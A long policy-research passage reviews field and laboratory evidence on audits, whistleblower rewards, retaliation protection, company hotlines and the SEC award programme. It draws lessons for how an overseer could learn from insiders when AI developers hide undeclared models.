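The same experiment also tested something much closer to a tip line. Officials had to explain their spending at three village meetings, which the local elite usually dominated. In some villages, Olken's team handed out several hundred invitations before each meeting. In others, the team attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations. Villagers could drop the form into a sealed box, and a team member read a summary of the comments at the meeting.

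The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and villagers filled in about 140 forms per meeting. But missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points with either method, too little to distinguish from chance. The forms slightly raised the chance that a meeting would lead to serious action, such as demanding money back or replacing a supplier, but this remained rare.

The forms' effect depended on who distributed them. Neighbourhood heads handed them out in a randomly chosen half of the villages, and schoolchildren took them home in the other half. The forms had no effect when distributed by the neighbourhood heads, who seem to have favoured supporters of the project. Distribution through schools reduced missing spending by 5 to 9 percentage points, about as much as guaranteed audits did. The estimates are imprecise, and some are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Still,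 they are a reason for an overseer not to let a company's management decide which employees hear about a reporting channel.

Knowing about a theft was not enough to make villagers act on it. Their suspicions matched the overcharging for materials better than the missing wages, yet the invitations reduced only the theft of wages. Olken's explanation is that a worker who challenges unpaid wages may get the money, whereas someone who complains about missing gravel gets only a slightly better road that everyone shares. An employee who reports a hidden AI model is like the villager who complains about gravel, because the benefit goes mainly to the public.

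The experiment is only loosely comparable to whistleblowing. Most of these villagers were outsiders judging a project from what they could see, whereas an engineer inside a company might have documents. The comments also went to a village meeting rather than to an inspector who could demand records. The experiment is therefore better evidence about public feedback than about what employees could tell a regulator.

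### Auditors whom polluters did not choose

In Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the factory no longer controls the auditor's job in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of the 473 factories in their sample to a new system.

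Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

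The ordinary audits were largely worthless. When engineers rechecked a sample of these plants, they found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the standard, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost most of them much more, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

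The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants they were assigned to than at plants that hired them, so the improvement probably did not come from better auditors joining the scheme. In response, the plants cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants discharged less into the water, but the proportion of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

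Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. The researchers argue that each change depends on the others to work. An auditor on a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings, and an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still have a reason to be lenient.

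In ACFE's survey and the professors' study of corporate fraud, companies mostly paid their own auditors, much as they did under Gujarat's old arrangement. The small shares of fraud those auditors exposed are therefore weak evidence that auditors would do poorly if an overseer assigned, paid and rechecked them.

In both experiments, however, the auditors knew where to look. The Indonesian auditors knew where each road was, and the Gujarat auditors knew which chimneys and drains to test, so neither group had to discover something it did not suspect existed. Independence would make an auditor more willing to report an undeclared AI model but would not help the auditor find it. Olken's engineers are a better precedent for finding one, because they measured everything that had gone into the road and compared the total with the accounts. The more demanding AI audits would do the same with computing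 power.

### Where to send the inspectors

More frequent checks do not always help much. In a separate experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate at which the state's own inspectors visited some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The sample covered 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments.

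The experiments in Indonesia and Gujarat changed different things, which may explain why their results seem at odds. The Indonesian villages went from a small chance of an audit to a certainty, and their officials faced public embarrassment over any theft. In Gujarat, the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the legal limit, so a random visit to a moderately dirty plant carried little threat. The researchers suspect that the extra visits achieved little because they went to the wrong plants.

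When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it spread its inspections very unevenly. Half of the plants received fewer than one a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues modeled the regulator's choices and simulated alternatives. They found that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

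That advantage is only indirect evidence for following up tips, because the regulator chose which plants to visit using its own judgement, not complaints. A direct test would send inspectors to some sites because of a complaint and to others at random, then compare what they found. But the researchers also found that the regulator in Gujarat had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and it still got three times the benefit from its chosen inspections. An insider who could name the worst plants would have given it much better information.

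## What makes insiders speak: laboratory and field studies

People are poor judges of whether they would report wrongdoing. In *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo, 2012), an experimenter made an unethical request of 149 participants, who could comply, refuse or report the experimenter to a higher authority. About 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported. Of a separate group of 138 people asked what they would do, only 4% expected to comply. Personality and background did not distinguish the participants who reported from those who obeyed.

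Only about 13 people reported, so the true rate could be well above or below 9%. The participants also had no salary or career at stake. But the gap between 4% and 77% is too wide to be explained by chance. An overseer should therefore put little weight on a survey in which AI staff promise to report a hidden model. Better evidence comes from studies that observed what people did when the reward, the protection or the reporting channel changed.

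### Money

Dyck and colleagues' evidence that False Claims Act rewards bring more healthcare employees forward depended on only four or five cases. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) examined 5,138 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the Act between 1994 and 2012.

Dey and colleagues used three appeals court rulings that each made whistleblowing pay better in one region of the United States. The 94 federal district courts belong to 12 regional circuits, and a ruling by a circuit's appeals court binds every district court in that circuit. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit limited the government's power to block settlements between whistleblowers and companies. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint, and in 2007 a Seventh Circuit case made it possible for penalties to far exceed the damages. They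 measured how much the number of lawsuits changed in the affected courts and subtracted the change in the other courts over the same years.

The affected courts received 6.9% more whistleblower lawsuits. The average court received only 2.9 a year, so that is roughly one extra lawsuit per court every five years. Filings did not fall elsewhere, so whistleblowers weren't just moving their cases to the more generous courts. The effect is modest, but the rulings only improved on the large rewards the Act already offered. The study can't show what happens when a government introduces rewards where none existed. It also depends on only three rulings, so an unrelated change in one of those regions could have affected the result.

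Dey and colleagues then looked at what happened to the whistleblowers. Among 897 employees who had complained inside the company before suing, 37% said the company fired them, 16% said it harassed them and 10% said it threatened them. Only about a fifth reported no retaliation. The employees said companies ignored 60% of the complaints and opened an internal investigation into 6%. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and people whose complaints the company resolved had no reason to sue, so the figures probably make companies look worse than they are.

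Their later careers were less bleak. The researchers found online profiles for 89 whistleblowers from listed companies, who took on average just over a year to find new work. The next job was at least as good as the old one for 52% of them and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. The researchers also matched 86 of the whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age and position at the same company. After the lawsuits, the whistleblowers lived in neighbourhoods with median incomes 7% to 9% lower, a gap of about $5,500 to $6,500 a year that lasted ten years. They were no more likely than their colleagues to go bankrupt or divorce. Neighbourhood income is only a rough guide to a person's salary, and public records do not show depression or anxiety.

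Dey and colleagues set this loss against the average reward:

expected reward = chance of a settlement × average settlement × whistleblower's share

With their figures, the expected award is 18.5% × $3.8 million × 20%, or about $140,000, enough to replace $6,500 a year for over 20 years. But more than four in five whistleblowers would receive nothing, and those who were paid waited four years on average. Someone with a mortgage might reasonably decline that gamble even though it pays on average.

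Court records leave out people who knew of a fraud and never sued, but laboratory experiments can include them because researchers ask every participant what they would do. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) recruited 471 participants through the University of California, Santa Barbara. They divided most of them into firms of one manager and two employees, and the rest played members of the public. A manager could break the law to double the firm's shared earnings, which benefited the employees but cost each member of the public money. Each employee had to say in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and automatically penalized the manager.

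The researchers varied three conditions. Some employees would receive $5 for reporting, leaving them $2.50 ahead. Some knew that the public could send them a smiling or frowning face afterwards. And in some sessions the public knew that the manager's crime cost them money, while in others they did not. The table gives the percentage of employees willing to report:

| Condition | No reward | Reward |
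|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its losses, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its losses, faces allowed | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its losses, no faces | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its losses, faces allowed | 18% | 57% |

In three of the four rows, the reward at least tripled the number willing to report. It made no difference in the fourth, where the public knew of its losses but could not respond. Butler and colleagues speculated that payment had displaced a moral motive, but they had not designed the experiment to explain such a result. When a reward was on offer and the public knew of its losses, the prospect of a smile or a frown from the public raised reporting from 21% to 57%. Butler and colleagues had suspected that public approval would appeal less to paid whistleblowers, who would expect the public to see them as greedy, but they found no sign of this.

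When the public did not know it had lost money, the prospect of being judged lowered reporting by about 16 percentage points. The employees seem to have expected disapproval from people who would see them as disloyal without knowing about the harm that led them to report.

Each percentage in the table is based on only 20 to 34 employees. The game also removed most of the uncertainty that a real whistleblower faces, since every report was true and every guilty manager was penalized. It is good evidence that money and approval can each affect the decision to report, but an overseer can't use it to decide how large a reward to offer. It also can't show whether rewards deter crime, because only about 8% of the 103 managers broke the law.

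### Protection

Losing a job does less damage when the state replaces more of the lost wages. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) therefore studied fear of retaliation by examining how the number of complaints from individual workplaces to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, changed after large increases in unemployment benefits. OSHA is suitable for such a study because employees prompt more than half of its inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025).

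After benefits rose, employees filed more safety complaints, and OSHA found more violations and imposed more penalties. Violations should not have risen if the extra complaints had been baseless. The effect appeared mainly at companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where workers had more reason to expect retaliation. This makes it more likely that the benefits worked by reducing fear. The study is weaker evidence about wrongdoing that is hard to recognise, since a worker can usually see that a machine has no guard. Benefits also don't protect workers from lawsuits, blacklisting or hostile colleagues.

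These results look better than those of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after which Dyck and colleagues found no rise in the share of frauds that employees exposed. One possible reason is that benefits arrive automatically, whereas whistleblowers may have to fight a former employer in court to use their legal protection. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that laws against retaliatory firing improved workplace safety only where employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them. They measured safety rather than tips, so the laws could have worked without encouraging more tips, but the result suggests that legal protection may do little if the penalties for ignoring it are weak.

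Protection also can't help people who don't know about it. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programmes, and that those who know of them may doubt that the regulator will investigate.

Generous protection can do harm if it encourages false reports. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) tested this in *Whistleblower Protection* with 600 participants at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, an employer could break a rule for profit, an employee could report it, and a prosecutor could pay to investigate. The employer could then dismiss the employee. Half of the employees, chosen at random each round, were so unproductive that the employer would gain by replacing them. If reporting protected them from dismissal, these employees had a reason to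 make a false report.

The researchers compared different rules for protecting employees who report, and also tested a version with no protection. The most generous rule protected an employee who made any report. It represented American and British laws that protect anyone who reasonably believes something is wrong. The strictest rule protected the employee only if an investigation confirmed the report.

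Employees were more willing to report real misconduct with any form of protection than with none. But the generous rule also produced false reports from unproductive employees, and prosecutors responded by investigating a smaller share of the reports they received. As a result, employers committed misconduct about as often as with no protection. The strict rule led to substantially fewer false reports and less misconduct than the generous one.

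The prosecutors' caution made sense given their payoffs. Investigating an innocent employer cost a prosecutor 20 points, while investigating a guilty one left the prosecutor 10 points better off than doing nothing. If p is the chance that a report is true, investigating pays when:

10 × p > 20 × (1 − p), which means p > 2/3

So a prosecutor would lose by investigating if more than a third of the reports were false. A real overseer could tolerate a much higher share of false reports. If finding a hidden frontier model were worth 99 times the cost of a wasted inquiry, investigating would be worthwhile whenever more than one report in a hundred was true. False reports would still use up staff time, but they would be much less likely to justify ignoring all tips.

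The strict rule also worked better in the laboratory than it would at a real company. In the main versions of the game, employees knew for certain whether the employer had broken the rule, and an investigation always established the truth, so an honest employee could count on protection whenever there was an investigation. An engineer who has overheard one remark about an undeclared model has no such assurance, and might stay silent if the law protected only confirmed reports.

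### Company hotlines

*Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) was the first systematic test of whether company hotlines work. The working paper, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), explains the method. Soltes randomly selected 250 companies from 685 large and medium-sized American ones and invented four inquiries, about bribery, financial manipulation, harassment and discrimination. In the bribery inquiry, a city council member who could influence decisions on the company's property wanted to use its car park for a child's school. Soltes sent the inquiries to each company's online or email hotline over two months and tested the phone lines separately.

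A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong web page. At one company, the person who answered the phone said that Soltes had the wrong number, then used caller ID to ring back and offer to take an "anonymous" report. Another company's anonymous email hotline accepted messages only from staff accounts that identified the sender. About 13% of companies explicitly discouraged anonymous reporting, and these tended to be companies whose characteristics predicted weak internal controls.

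About 90% of the companies with working hotlines replied within two weeks, which counts against the suspicion that hotlines are purely for show. The quality of the replies varied. Of the 46 companies that answered the question about the car park directly, without asking for more details, about half said yes.

A prompt reply doesn't mean that anyone would have investigated. Soltes framed the inquiries as requests for advice and sent no further information, partly to avoid causing the companies expense, so the study could not follow a case to its end. The working paper quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, who said its hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year but nobody adequately investigated them before 2014. Staff later found that more than seven calls over two years had pointed to the same theft, which cost the company over $100,000. Acting on the first call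 might have limited the loss to $7,000.

Hotline records give a broader view of how internal whistleblowing systems are used, but weaker evidence of their effects. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed a hotline provider's records of nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer lawsuits and lower government fines. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) conclude that a high number of reports is a sign that management is trying to address problems early, and not necessarily that the company has more problems.

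That may be right, but the data can't establish that the hotlines prevented the lawsuits. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines* quotes the researchers' finding that companies with weak governance, weak internal controls or signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less. Such companies would probably have had more legal trouble with or without a hotline. Overseers therefore shouldn't treat a lack of hotline reports as reassuring. An AI developer that reported no internal complaints about undeclared work might have nothing to hide, or its staff might not trust the hotline.

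Allegations against senior executives are harder for a company to handle than ordinary complaints. *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (University of New Hampshire, 2010) describes an experiment in which 83 experienced members of audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's accounts, assessed an allegation that executives had falsified financial reports. They tended to investigate too little when the allegation was anonymous. The magazine strategy+business reports an average budget of about $24,000 for investigating an anonymous allegation, compared with $40,000 otherwise. According to the magazine, anonymous reports are harder to investigate because nobody can question the source, but board members who pursue such a case may also risk their own positions.

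The experiment used a hypothetical case, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. Anonymity makes employees more willing to report, but it also makes it easier for the board to justify doing little about the report. An outside body that knows the whistleblower's identity but keeps it confidential would avoid part of this problem, because its investigators could ask questions without revealing the source to the company.

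### False reports and bypassed managers

Paying for tips remains controversial. Mondaq's *New Whistleblower Rules Encourage a Nation of Paid Informants*, an opinion piece from May 2026, questions whether rewards distort what people report. Critics also predict that rewards will produce baseless accusations and that employees will go straight to the government instead of giving the company a chance to fix the problem.

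The first prediction has some apparent support. Dey and colleagues obtained court documents for False Claims Act lawsuits, fewer than 30% of which ended in a settlement. In an early version of this work, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) noted that such a low rate raises the concern that the programme triggers many meritless allegations. But a case can fail for lack of proof even if the accusation is true. Many cases also fail when no reward is offered. OSHA, which handles retaliation complaints but doesn't pay for them, dismissed 56% of the nearly 28,000 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, according to figures that Mechtenberg and colleagues cite.

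A better test is whether the quality of lawsuits fell when rewards rose. After the three appeals rulings, the Department of Justice spent 36.5% longer on average investigating whistleblower lawsuits in the affected courts. The share of these lawsuits that it joined rose by about 3%, as did the share that ended in settlement. Dey and colleagues argue that the department would have dismissed a flood of worthless claims quickly. They considered whether officials had worked harder because more money was at stake, but found significantly smaller changes in cases the department brought itself.

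This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the rulings also changed how cases ended. The Ninth Circuit's decision made it easier for whistleblowers to settle without the government's approval, and it gave the government a new reason to join cases, which was to stop companies from settling for too little. These changes, rather than better information, could explain some of the increase in settlements. Still, the critics predicted that quality would fall, and nothing in these data suggests that it did.

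The second prediction has less support. When rewards rose, the proportion of employees who had complained internally before suing did not fall. The 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, which rules out a large decline. Soltes notes that most whistleblowers who went to the SEC had told their company first.

About 30% of lawsuits by employees who went straight to the authorities ended in settlement, compared with 25% for those who had complained internally first, so skipping the company was not a sign of a weak case. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, and that those companies were less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Employees seem to have bypassed their managers when they had good reason to.

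The court records leave out anyone who complained internally and was satisfied with the response. If higher rewards led some of those people to sue instead, the company would have lost a chance to correct the problem, and the study might not detect that loss. The loss would matter if a junior employee were stealing, but much less if the company's leaders were hiding something from an overseer.

### What carries over to AI researchers

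A senior AI researcher has much more money to lose than most of the people in these studies. Dey and colleagues compare the average reward of $140,000 with about three years' pay for an ordinary employee, and they doubt that such sums would persuade senior managers. Upper managers filed only about 4% of the employee lawsuits. A reward of that size would be even less persuasive to a researcher whose company can cancel their valuable shares.

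Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million in shares if dismissed and thinks reporting carries a 50% chance of dismissal. The expected loss is $1 million before counting any salary. If one tip in five led to an award, close to the settlement rate Dey and colleagues used, the award would have to reach $5 million for the researcher to break even. A successful tip might also reduce the value of shares the researcher already owns. Modest rewards may therefore work well for technicians, contractors and junior staff but do little to persuade the people who know most about a hidden model.

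Unemployment benefits would make even less difference to someone with a high salary. But the principle that people speak more readily when losing their job harms them less should still apply. For this group, that would mean protecting their shares, paying their legal costs or making sure that another employer would hire them. None of these studies tested such measures.

The other difficulty is that the researcher may be worried about something lawful. The employees in Butler and colleagues' study knew that their manager had broken the law. If an AI model seems dangerous but breaks no rule, there is no penalty for an award programme to share. A rule that protected only reports of confirmed violations would not protect the researcher either. Protecting reports of reasonable concerns about danger would cover the researcher but lead to more mistaken reports. The case is simpler when a company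 hides a model from an overseer with a legal right to know about it, provided that staff know what the company had to declare.

Where money isn't enough to make insiders speak, overseers have to rely on other motives. Some people will report without a reward, as between 9% and 23% of the employees in Butler and colleagues' study were willing to do so at their own expense. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that prosocial rewards, which benefit others instead of the whistleblower, also made people more willing to report and motivated them no less than cash. A donation might therefore appeal to a wealthy researcher who would dislike being paid to inform on colleagues, although nobody in the study stood to lose millions in shares. Public approval is a less dependable motive. The prospect of judgement discouraged reporting in the sessions where the public did not know it had lost money, and a hidden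 model that has not yet hurt anyone resembles that situation, which is a reason to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential.

The findings about hotlines apply more directly, because employees can't report through a broken hotline, whether they are rich or poor. Soltes suggests that the FBI could check companies' hotlines by calling them, as the study did. An overseer could also check AI developers' hotlines, and its own, by sending test reports at intervals and recording who answers, how soon, and whether the reporter stays anonymous.

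## The SEC whistleblower programme: design and results

The SEC has offered whistleblowers far more money than any laboratory study could. Congress created its award programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The programme's rules are public and the SEC reports on the results every year, so anyone designing an award programme for AI can check which parts would apply there.

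### From a tip to an award

To qualify for an award, a whistleblower must volunteer original information. Information doesn't count as voluntary if the SEC had already asked the person about the same subject. Original information comes from the person's own knowledge, or from an analysis that reveals something the public does not generally know. The whistleblower need not work for the company, and 38% of the people who received awards in the fiscal year ending September 2024 were outsiders.

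Whistleblowers can also lose an award by going to the SEC too late. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme but took the same information to the SEC only when its investigation was well under way. A federal appeals court agreed with the SEC that this ruled out an award. Under similar rules, an AI researcher who spoke to the press before contacting an overseer could also be denied an award.

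A whistleblower can file anonymously through a lawyer, but has to reveal their identity to the SEC before it will pay. The lawyer can pass on investigators' questions, which avoids the main weakness of anonymous hotline reports. The SEC also removes from its published orders anything that might identify the whistleblower, usually including the name of the case. *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (8 April 2026) blacks out even the percentage of the award.

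Lawyers, accountants and market specialists in the SEC's Office of Market Intelligence sort the tips. The SEC may use a promising tip to open an investigation or to help with one already open. Of the 47 people who received awards in fiscal 2024, 27 had prompted a new investigation or examination and 20 had contributed to an existing one.

If the SEC wins a case and the sanctions exceed $1 million, it posts a notice on its website. Whistleblowers then have 90 days to apply for an award. Staff ask the investigators what each applicant contributed and make a preliminary decision, which the applicant can contest. The commissioners can review the result before it becomes final, and an applicant who loses can appeal to a federal court.

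The award must be between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. The SEC pays a larger share to people who provided important information, helped during the investigation or used the company's internal reporting system. It pays less to people who delayed reporting without good reason, took part in the misconduct or interfered with the internal system. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it reduced eight awards that year for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct.

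The SEC presumes that a whistleblower should get the full 30% when the largest possible award is $5 million or less and the whistleblower did nothing that would count against them. It followed this presumption about 90% of the time in fiscal 2024.

### An award in numbers

Suppose an accountant reports that a listed company has inflated its revenue. The SEC orders the company to pay $15 million but manages to collect only $9 million. The largest possible award on the full $15 million would be $4.5 million, so the presumption applies:

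award = 30% × $9 million = $2.7 million

If a colleague later sent a useful tip and the SEC gave the accountant two-thirds of the award, the accountant would get $1.8 million. After paying a lawyer a third of that, the accountant would keep $1.2 million.

If the company had gone bankrupt without paying, the accountant would have received nothing. In fiscal 2025 a whistleblower identified key witnesses and documents and saved the SEC's staff a lot of time, but had not been paid by the time of the final order because the SEC had not collected any money.

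Awards also jump sharply at the $1 million threshold. A whistleblower whose tip leads to a sanction of exactly $1 million gets nothing, while one whose tip leads to a sanction of $1.1 million, fully collected, gets between $110,000 and $330,000. The SEC lists a record award of $279 million from May 2023. Since no award can exceed 30% of the money collected, the authorities must have collected at least $930 million in that matter.

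The SEC would have to collect at least $16.7 million to pay the $5 million that the AI researcher in the earlier example would need to break even.

### Who cannot claim, or must wait

Some of the people best placed to notice fraud cannot normally claim an award. The SEC's rules exclude compliance staff, internal auditors and outside investigators hired by the company, along with directors and officers who learn of a problem through the company's internal reporting system. External auditors are largely ineligible for awards based on what they learn about a client in a legally required audit. These people already have a duty to deal with misconduct, and the SEC did not want to give them a reason to withhold what they find so they can claim an award.

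Compliance staff and internal auditors are generally barred from awards, but they can claim one if they reasonably believe that a report is needed to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They also become eligible once 120 days have passed since they reported the problem to a senior person such as the chief compliance officer.

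A whistleblower programme for AI that copied this exclusion could shut out the safety staff who test models for dangerous abilities. They might be the first to learn of an ability the developer hasn't declared. A 120-day wait would be a smaller obstacle, but a developer could train and use a new model in that time.

Other employees don't have to wait. If they report to the company first and contact the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats their information as having arrived on the day they told the company, so they don't lose priority to someone who went to the SEC in the meantime. One whistleblower received more than $37 million after persistent internal complaints led the employer to investigate and report itself. These rules may help explain why most SEC whistleblowers tell their companies first, as Soltes noted.

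### Agreements that silence staff

Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act on the wording of an agreement alone. It brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR, without knowing of any employee whom KBR's agreement had stopped from contacting it.

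The SEC brought 11 cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, more than in any earlier year. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over settlements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative. GQG Partners, an investment firm, paid $500,000 for requiring 12 job candidates to sign agreements that barred them from volunteering confidential information to government agencies, and for making a former employee affirm that they had not reported the firm. Seven other companies paid just over $3 million in total for using agreements that, among other things, made employees give up their right to a whistleblower award.

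This part of the programme could help at AI companies straight away, and whistleblowers relied on it in 2024 when they complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC, so a developer could comply while still forbidding staff to speak to an AI overseer.

### Retaliation after *Digital Realty*

Dodd-Frank also lets whistleblowers sue employers who retaliate against them, and a successful claimant can recover twice their lost pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC before the company dismissed him.

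Employees of listed companies who report internally can still use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but they must first complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and they receive single rather than double back pay. An employee who wants the stronger protection must therefore contact the SEC before the retaliation happens. This requirement works against the award rules, which encourage internal reports, and it leaves employees with weaker protection if they trust a manager who then retaliates.

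The SEC can also bring cases against employers that retaliate, but it rarely does. From the start of the programme to September 2024 it brought five, compared with 32 over attempts to impede reporting. Most whistleblowers who suffer retaliation have to pursue their employer without the SEC's help.

### Awards since 2023

The SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, compared with $255 million to 47 people in 2024 and about $600 million to 68 people in 2023. It also issued final denials to 275 people in 2025, so about 15% of those who received a final decision got an award.

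Between October and December 2025, the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, the SEC rejected all 24 award claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Advocates warned that people would stop sending tips if the SEC stopped paying for them. But Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) quotes Sean McKessy, a partner at the law firm who was the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, as seeing "reason for cautious optimism".

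Awards recovered in 2026. *SEC Continues Flood of Whistleblower Awards* (Smoak, 2026) counts six in early April, four in mid-June, ten around the start of July and fourteen orders in the last nine days of September. The SEC's annual report for fiscal 2026, published on 16 November, put the year's total at 65 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). That is more than twice the 2025 total, though well below the totals for 2023 and 2024.

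A few large cases account for most of these swings. The record award made up nearly half of the 2023 total, and $98 million of the $255 million awarded in 2024 came from a single case. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, found that three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded by August 2026, while 14 others had each received less than $500,000. A typical successful whistleblower therefore gets far less than the average award.

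The total also depends on how much the SEC makes offenders pay. Orrick (2026), a law firm, puts the money ordered in fiscal 2025 at about $2.7 billion, excluding one old Ponzi scheme case and sums that the SEC treated as paid in other proceedings. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, or $860 million excluding sums that a court treated as paid elsewhere. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* notes that the agency also brought 22% fewer cases. Outten & Golden (2026), another law firm, reports that the SEC's staff shrank by 17% during fiscal 2025.

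Even if every 2026 case had begun with a tip and the SEC collected all $860 million in sanctions, it could pay whistleblowers at most $258 million. Awards come well after the tips that earn them, so the fall in sanctions will probably hold down awards for several years, whatever percentages the SEC awards.

### What the ratio of tips to awards means

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025 and gave awards to 48 people, or about one person for every 560 tips. Much of this gap has causes other than worthless tips.

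Two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips. The same two had sent over 14,000 in 2024 and nearly 7,000 in 2023. Leaving them out changes the ratio a great deal:

| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips from the two prolific filers | People who received awards | Tips per award | Tips per award without the two filers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | 68 | 270 | About 170 |
| 2024 | About 24,980 | Over 14,000 | 47 | About 530 | About 230 |
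| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | 48 | About 560 | About 310 |

The ratio also compares tips from one year with awards for tips from earlier years. An award comes only after an investigation, a court case, the 90-day application period and the review of claims. If that took five years, the right comparison for 2025 would be the roughly 6,900 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2020, or about 140 tips per award.

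Many useful tips never earn an award. A tip may stop a fraud but lead to a sanction of only $800,000, which is below the programme's $1 million threshold, or it may confirm something investigators already suspected. The sender may miss the deadline to apply. Several people may report the same fraud, and the SEC may use only the first or most detailed account. The ratio of awards to tips is therefore a poor measure of how many tips are true, but it is better evidence of how much sorting an agency must do to find the few that lead to large penalties.

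An AI overseer would probably hear from fewer people than the SEC does, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models. But if it accepted tips from the public, it could receive thousands of complaints about chatbots. It could group tips by sender, so that one frequent sender does not delay the review of everyone else's tips. The SEC can permanently bar people who submit three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025.

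Advocates' warning that smaller awards would reduce the number of tips has not come true so far. Without the two prolific filers, the SEC received about 11,400 tips in 2023, 11,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, while awards fell by 90%. This is only weak evidence that awards don't matter, because most people who sent tips in 2025 could not have known how little the SEC would pay that year. Tips from 2026 onwards will be a better test, particularly those from senior employees with a lot to lose.

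### Does the programme reduce fraud?

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) matched government records of employees' complaints with cases against companies that had misstated their finances. When a whistleblower was involved, regulators began proceedings sooner, companies and employees paid larger penalties, and guilty executives received longer prison sentences. This supports the view that insiders provide evidence investigators would struggle to get elsewhere.

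Employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, though, which would bring heavy penalties anyway. Most of the cases also began before the SEC's programme existed, so while the study is evidence that whistleblowers are useful, it can't show that awards produce more of them.

Two later studies looked at deterrence, which the SEC's statistics cannot measure because a fraud that nobody commits leaves no record. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies that already faced a similar threat. Several states had laws that rewarded people for exposing fraud against the state, and these laws could reach companies whose shares a state pension fund owned. The SEC's programme should therefore have made less difference to those companies. Berger and Lee estimated that it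 reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies by 12% to 22% relative to the others.

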